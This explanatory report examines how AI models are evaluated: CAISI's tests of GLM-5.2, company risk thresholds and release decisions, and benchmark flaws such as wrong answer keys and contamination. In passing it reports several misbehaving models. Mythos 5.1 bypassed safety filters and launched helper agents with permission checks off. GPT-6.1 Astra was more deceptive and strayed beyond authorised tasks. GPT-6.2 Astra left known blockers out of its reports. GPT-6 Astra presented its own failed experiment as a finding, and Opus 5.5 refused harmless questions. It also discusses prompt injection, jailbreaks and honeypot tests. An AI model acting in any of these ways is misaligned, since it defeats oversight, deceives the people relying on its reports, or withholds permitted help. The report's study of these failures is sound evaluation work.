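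CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It judged the model to be as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
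|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not given | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
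| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

By the standards of AI 800-2, CAISI did best at running the tests and disclosing its methods. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the set-up worked. It also published the computing budgets and explained which safeguards were on. For the ability tests, it switched off the American models' external filters so that refusals were less likely to lower their scores.

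CAISI's objective is much vaguer. It set out to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models, but it did not connect the tests to a particular decision. An official who wants to know how much GLM-5.2 helps criminals needs different evidence from an agency that wants to use it for programming.

Some of the benchmarks also no longer distinguish between the models. On three sets of school mathematics problems, all five models scored between 95% and 100%. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for these tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, so the choice of prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

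Z.ai and CAISI disagree about how well GLM-5.2 programs. Z.ai placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models processed similar amounts of text. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench and by 12 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

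Training on public test material could explain the wider gap, but so could the different tasks. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench to find out. CAISI scores each model on PortBench by the highest share of hidden checks its program passed, but doesn't say how many attempts the model had. CAISI also acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Z.ai's claim could therefore partly reflect a more generous set-up.

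CAISI's headline comparison with GPT-5.2 rests on a statistical method called item response theory, originally developed for school exams. Each AI model gets one ability level, θ, and each task one difficulty level, δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and converted the ability levels into points. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so if one model has a 50% chance at a task, a model that scores 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

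Using a single number makes progress easy to track, but it relies on the assumption that a model which is better at one task is better at all of them. The table shows otherwise even within hacking, where GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but far lower on ExploitBench, so CAISI's separate score for hacking doesn't solve the problem. Readers also can't check the headline claim against the report's table of scores, which omits GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

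The standard errors on ExploitBench look too small to cover more than the benchmark itself. The benchmark has 41 vulnerabilities, all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI gives Mythos Preview a standard error of 1.1 points. If that figure allowed for the choice of vulnerabilities, the model's scores on individual ones would vary by only about 7 points around the average (1.1 × √41 ≈ 7). That is unlikely, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. The error probably describes what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, and is little guide to how the models would do against other software. This does not put GLM-5.2's ranking on ExploitBench in doubt, because it is far behind the three American models. The report also does not mention whether anyone read the agents' logs for cheating, a problem covered in "Can a test be trusted when the model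 recognises or games it?"

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 produced different results depending on whether the requests were openly malicious. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to build working attacks without being told of any criminal purpose. CAISI reported both results and noted that anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards entirely.

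GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave long but wrong instructions would therefore look more dangerous on this test than one that gave a short, accurate hint.

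## What do companies test before release, and which risks do they leave out?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models most thoroughly for help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and loss of human control. In most of these areas, they have described in advance an ability that would require them to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also test how their models treat children and people in mental distress, but they report those results mainly as comparisons with older models, and neither has published a threshold at which poor results would delay a release. Their latest reports contain very little about privacy.

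### How the thresholds work

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. A threshold usually describes a dangerous ability in words and commits the company to certain safeguards once a model has that ability.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models OpenAI launched on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra also reached High for self-improvement.

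A company can still sell a model that reaches the top level. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without human direction. At this level the framework requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff are using the model. The company isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored its full runs. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and permissions, and the results can block the model's use inside the company. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first.

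Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company also looked at AI research and found no significant acceleration overall, although models were automating some parts of the process.

Even when a company sets its thresholds before testing a model, they can differ from the ones it applied to the previous model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

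Meta and xAI published narrower frameworks in 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August) covered malicious use and loss of control, and it set numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easier to check than Anthropic's or OpenAI's verbal descriptions, but the honesty limit would have allowed the release of a model that lied in 45% of cases.

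### One decision from start to finish

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 could help people develop a chemical or biological weapon that nobody had made before. Anthropic's threshold for this is CB-2, which a model reaches when it could substitute for rare experts. Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons.

Anthropic uses both automated tests and tests with people. For the previous model, Mythos 5.1, it ran automated tests in which the model designed RNA sequences and predicted which versions of a virus's protein shell would package DNA correctly. For Mythos 5.2, it also had people use the model to work on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants on each. Graders scored the reports they submitted.

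*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review, quotes the main results from the card. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour working days, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours in the participants' estimates.

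However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were novel and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2 and released it to the public as Fable 5.2, with biology safeguards on.

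The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for this decision. The time savings are harder to interpret because participants and graders estimated them. They don't come from a comparison with people who worked without the model, like the one in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A real weapons programme would also have far longer than 16 hours, so a weak plan after two days doesn't show what the same people could achieve with the model in six months.

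Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have triggered CB-2. Anthropic partly answers this in its September card for Opus 5.5, where it explains that it considered several weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 "disqualifying" for CB-2 and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. Presumably, a model that overcame those weaknesses would reach the threshold. But if the best report on the next model scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility, outsiders will not be able to predict what Anthropic will decide.

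### A disputed threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research involves a number, but people still disagree about whether a model triggers it. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In early November, the evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

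The policy also applies if the company expects such an acceleration. On 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. This is compatible with the system card's statement, which was about the current model. But someone who read only the part of the system card about that model's effects would have missed the more important conclusion, that Anthropic had met the threshold.

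The twofold threshold is also imprecise, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. If progress doubled but a quarter of the increase came from buying more chips, AI would account for a 1.75-fold acceleration, which is below the threshold. A small change in how much of the increase the company attributes to chips can therefore change the outcome. METR's estimate was so close to 2 that this kind of judgement mattered more than the measurement.

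### Coverage by risk area

The table below compares the three companies, mainly using reports from September to November 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Is enough public to judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tested; thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 | Tested; High and Critical | Tested; critical capability level | Partly. Anthropic names no score that would mean CB-2 |
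| Cybersecurity | Tested, but reported separately from its policy's thresholds | Tested; High and Critical | Tested; critical capability level | Partly. OpenAI's Critical level is a description in words |
| AI research | Tested; threshold based on acceleration | Tested; High and Critical | Assessed; no significant overall acceleration found | Hardly. Anthropic relies on internal measures |
| Loss of control | Tested; overall risk rated "low" | Tested; some tests can block internal use | Tested; critical capability level | Partly. The conclusions depend heavily on judgement |
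| Persuasion | Tested; threshold with tiers | Not a tracked category since 2025 | Tested; critical capability level | No for Anthropic, which called its result inconclusive |
| Child safety | Tested; no release threshold | Tested; no release threshold | No threshold in its frontier framework | Partly. Scores don't show how often harm occurs |
| Mental health | Tested; no release threshold | Tested; no release threshold | No threshold in its frontier framework | Partly, for the same reason |
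| Bias | Tested; no release threshold | No chapter on it in the GPT-6 Astra card | No threshold in its frontier framework | Partly for Anthropic |
| Privacy | Tests of requests for help with tracking and surveillance | No chapter on it in the GPT-6 Astra card | No threshold in its frontier framework | No |

The persuasion result is a rare case in which a model's score reached a threshold and the company set the score aside. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safety training on its ability to run a covert influence campaign. It scored in the Tier 2 range of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to influence are simulated.

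Both reasons are sound, but simulated targets would also make a low score unreliable, so this test could not have given Anthropic much reassurance. Three weeks later the company used the same kind of evaluation on a version of Opus 5.5, which scored slightly lower. A trial with consenting human participants would be more informative, though it would be slower and raise its own ethical questions.

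To assess the risk of loss of control, Anthropic sets out a long argument instead of relying on one score. Its August report makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that undetected severe, general misalignment is very unlikely. Critics can challenge individual steps, but "unlikely" and "very unlikely" are hard to combine into an overall probability. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It now rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", having become less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

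The tests for everyday harms are less closely tied to decisions. OpenAI builds many of them from difficult real conversations in which its earlier models responded poorly, and runs them without the product's outer safeguards. GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI warns against using these scores to estimate how often problems occur in normal use. A parent can learn from them that the new model is safer than the old one, but not how often a teenager will get a harmful answer.

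Anthropic has released models even after some of their everyday scores got worse. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. These declines may have been too small to justify a delay, especially since the finished product has other protections. But without a threshold, an outsider can't tell how large a decline would have delayed a release.

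Companies also test how well a model resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. On one internal test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent.

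### What studies of coverage have found

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) drew on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 183 post-release evaluations, and interviews with developers. It covered subjects including bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices. Developers' reporting on these was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofit groups covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously than developers did.

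Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what it paid content moderators, or how much computing infrastructure it used. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The study measured what companies published, so it could not detect tests they kept private. It also predates California's law, which would not have changed the result much because it concerns catastrophic risk.

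McCaslin and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. The standard includes a three-page template. Anthropic's report on the Mythos 5.2 trial covers the first two points fairly well but is weaker on the third, because it leaves unclear what result would have changed the decision.

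The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological terrorism. Of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades reflect expert reviewers' opinions of a company's whole approach to safety, including its governance and policy positions, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of its tests.

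### Languages, long use, groups of agents and internal use

Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Mythos 5.1's output varies by language. The card includes two multilingual benchmarks among its tests of ability, but its safety chapters have no section comparing how well safeguards work in different languages. A model that recognises a suicidal message in English may not recognise one in Tagalog.

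The effects of long-term use are difficult to test before release. Companies do test conversations with many turns, and OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models respond to people in mental distress. OpenAI has also added a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. But dependence on a chatbot may develop over months, and a simulated user cannot show whether a real person has stopped seeing friends. A developer would need to follow consenting users over time, so it could get much of the evidence only after release.

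Companies are starting to test groups of agents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI included tests of unintended communication between agents in the GPT-6 Astra card. These tests check whether an agent searches for messages unprompted and whether it engages with messages from outside agents. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on multi-agent work, but it covers how well groups of agents write software. A single agent's behaviour may be a poor guide to how a thousand behave together, because one agent can treat another's mistake as an instruction.

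A company's own staff often use a model before the public does, and with fewer restrictions. Anthropic therefore reviews models before deploying them internally, and its August report covers an unreleased model it calls Model 2. OpenAI now limits the use of new Astra models before giving them to staff more widely as coding agents. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

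Internal monitoring can catch behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that the company monitored. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Readers can't tell how many cases there were without knowing the total number of outputs monitored. If the total were 100 million, for example, there could have been almost 10,000 cases.

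### The model OpenAI held back

Tests sometimes change a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

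No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require it either, since its three tracked categories cover capabilities and the problem here was how the model tended to behave. Heavy scrutiny since the Hugging Face break-in may have made OpenAI more cautious. The state laws require a report only when a company makes a model available, so OpenAI did not have to publish the failing scores, and outsiders have only the company's account and press reports.

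OpenAI continued the 6.1 generation with GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026, covers this model. The tests it lists include whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness that testers plant to tempt it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the model's predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, a problem the system card covers in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI was willing to release a model that was somewhat worse than an earlier one on a measure of honesty.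 GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably much worse, or worse in more ways, but without its scores nobody outside OpenAI can tell how bad the results had to be for the company to shelve a model.

OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the two 6.2 models would refuse, because a test showed that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before. Small corrections like this are probably more common than cancelled releases.

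### Where practice exceeds the law

The frontier-model laws require much less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish, as the table shows. Only California's law is in force so far.

| Subject | Duty under the state laws | What companies do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one and follow it | All three have one and choose their own thresholds | Meets the law |
| Scores that trigger a threshold | None required | Anthropic gives none for CB-2 | Meets the law |
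| Timing | Report by the time of release | OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on launch day | Meets the law |
| Test results | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and Google's report more than 90 | Exceeds it |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they took part | All three used some | Exceeds it, since a company may use none |
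| Internal use | Send the state confidential summaries | Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report | Exceeds it |
| Everyday harms | None | Anthropic and OpenAI publish tests on child safety and mental health | Exceeds it |
| A bad result | No set consequence | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded it in this case |

The companies go beyond the law mostly by disclosing more and covering more subjects in their tests than it requires. They rarely commit to taking a specific action if a model reaches a specific score, a promise that California could enforce.

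Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its way of complying with California's law and the EU's code of practice. California might be able to enforce only the promises in the compliance framework, even where the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy goes further. How much this matters depends on how closely the two documents overlap.

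### Late and thin reports

Before California's law took effect, companies sometimes published their test reports weeks after releasing a model. Until then, people used the model without any account of how the company had tested it for dangerous abilities. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* is dated 20 August, about six weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card only in April.

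The large reports of late 2026 came out closer to release. Google announced its next model on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it that day as "rolling out soon", and the safety report is dated October. The deadline under California's law does not run from the announcement, so these dates are not evidence of a breach.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, 3 September, but later had to add to it and correct it. Six days after launch, it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. To reduce confusion, it also removed a metric-comparison plot from the section on whether the model reasons about how it will be graded. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The published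 scores had been wrong for 19 days because OpenAI had set up the original test incorrectly.

OpenAI deserves some credit for dating the changes and explaining them in a public log. But frequent updates make the record harder to follow. Of eight recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, four are addenda or updates to earlier cards. A customer who wants to know how OpenAI tested the current version may have to read the original card, its change log and one or more addenda, and work out which results still apply.

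## Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Most AI benchmarks measure something real, but often something narrower than their names suggest. A model that scores 90% on a set of programming tasks can do most of those tasks. Whether it could do a programmer's job, or help a criminal, depends on how closely the tasks resemble that work and on whether the answers and scoring were right. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Companies rely heavily on benchmark scores in their system cards, so weak construct validity affects much of the evidence they publish.

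### From a score to a claim

Benchmark developers define an ability, choose tasks to represent it, write an answer key and decide how to score a model's replies. Someone then uses the score to support a claim about what the model will do outside the test. A mistake at any of these steps can make the claim wrong.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The benchmark is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", and a reply counts as correct if it exactly matches the answer key. A model might fail because it wrote the right number in the wrong format, or do very well without being able to reason about anything harder than school arithmetic.

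Bean and colleagues studied how well researchers handle these steps. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about the articles.

| Step | Findings from the 445 articles |
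|---|---|
| Defining the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but experts disagree about 47.8% of those definitions |
| Choosing tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get |
| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with the key |
| Comparing models | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Supporting the claim | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability |

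Some abilities, such as "harmlessness", have no agreed definition, so two benchmarks of the same ability could rank the same models differently and both be defensible. Benchmarks can also fall short because they use whatever data is available. Some reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would perform with larger ones.

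The review covers academic articles up to 2024 and provides little evidence about the private tests that companies use now. Some of the answers also depended on judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the review is better evidence of how rarely researchers check their benchmarks than of how many benchmarks are bad.

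### Wrong answer keys

The section "What do California, New York and Illinois require?" described an imaginary company whose chief executive reviews any model that scores above 95% on 200 biology questions. If 20 of the answers in the key (10%) were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and the chief executive would not review it.

For less than perfect models, the expected score is:

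score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*

Here *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, *e* is the share of answers in the key that are wrong, and *m* is the chance that a wrong reply matches a wrong key. With four options and random mistakes, *m* is 1/3. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly would then score about 81.3%, so errors in the key shrink the real 10-point gap between this model and the perfect one to 8.7 points. The formula assumes that the model's mistakes and the key's mistakes are unrelated. If both are more common on hard questions, errors in the key will distort scores most on the questions that matter most for comparing strong models.

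A score well above 90% on this test would be suspicious, because the model would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. It would do that only if it had seen the key in training or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

Even easy questions need a lot of checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, contains questions that people can answer without special knowledge, each expanded into a family of similar questions. A first check with human volunteers left 251 families, and an audit then removed 115 of them (46%) because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The paper does not give a separate figure for wrong answers. Errors are probably harder to catch in specialist virology questions, because few people can check the answers.

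Benchmark makers can also fix a test after publishing it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have issued a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, their very difficult test of reasoning across many disciplines. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so fixing a test makes it harder to track progress over time.

### Tests that reject correct work

For many programming tasks, software tests take the place of an answer key. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on one public benchmark that works this way, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bug reports. A model sees a bug report and the program's code, but not the tests, and its repair counts only if it passes all of them. The tests come from the original programmers' repair, so a different repair can fail even if it fixes the bug.

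OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had removed faulty tasks from an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

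In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a programmer who chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked work that the bug report didn't describe. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check the repair of three. The other seven had various flaws.

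OpenAI picked tasks that models found difficult, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500. An engineer who fixed every bug correctly but guessed none of the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%.

CAISI measured a pass rate of 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If CAISI ran all 500 tasks, the model passed about 448, including at least 30 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have passed some of those by guessing well or because it had seen the answers.

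### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified, because the bugs come from public projects and the fixes are online.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task involved Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting might have been added around Django 4.1. A better programmer who had never seen the later version would probably have failed.

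OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see how much they could reproduce from memory. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the bug report and the fix word for word, including line numbers. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so nobody can use this experiment to correct the published scores.

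Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a review by a research group that runs and grades benchmarks, also rates the benchmark "Flawed". According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, eight other reviews that Epoch announced in October 2026 found one benchmark sound, three flawed, and four with too little information to judge.

OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and milder contamination and no model could reproduce a complete repair. Another solution is to keep the questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench, though outsiders then can't check for wrong answer keys or unfair tests. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their 544 questions and keeping the rest private.

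Researchers can also use material too new to have been discussed much online. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game nearly ten years old, and then on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But a model that depended entirely on memorised advice about the old game would probably have done badly at the new one.

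Contamination can happen by accident when a company collects training data from the web. The section "Can a test be trusted when the model recognises or games it?" covers deliberate training towards a test.

### Saturated tests and consistent answers

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Flawed tasks can cause saturation at scores well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's article. Many of the remaining tasks had flaws that could make a good programmer fail them, so the small gain did not necessarily mean that progress was slowing.

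Kelly and colleagues got more information out of a nearly saturated test by scoring it more strictly. Their questions are simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, in which small details change but the task stays the same. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

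For one question, the score is the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, are all correct:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*, and *c* is the number of correct tries. If five of a question's six tries are correct, the result is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one mistake in 24 tries cuts it from 100% to 33%.

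Scores were bound to fall somewhat under such a strict measure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have had about a 70% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it got about 2% of the questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time. Its errors therefore came mainly from particular questions rather than from inconsistent answers to the same question. A user would not have discovered this by repeating a question, but might have by changing a detail. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

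Small gaps in ordinary accuracy also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, but counting refusals and technical failures as correct would have closed only 4.4 points of that gap.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because the human volunteers weren't asked to answer each question 16 times. Working without tools, the volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is below the top models' accuracy on the full set.

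People and models made different kinds of mistakes. People were least accurate on mathematics and logic, while errors in interpreting images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Someone who judges a model by how it handles hard problems may therefore not expect it to miscount the mugs in an image.

### Scores and real work

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of ability. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

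Like CAISI's single score for ability, Epoch's index can hide differences between fields. Lee compared two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 points to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. A company that used the overall index to choose a programming assistant would have chosen the wrong model.

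Benchmarks also often leave out parts of real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, from October. It had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee and had one attempt, without human help.

The models did best when the task was clearly defined, as benchmark tasks usually are. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. It could not have made this mistake on a benchmark that supplied the experiment and required only an analysis.

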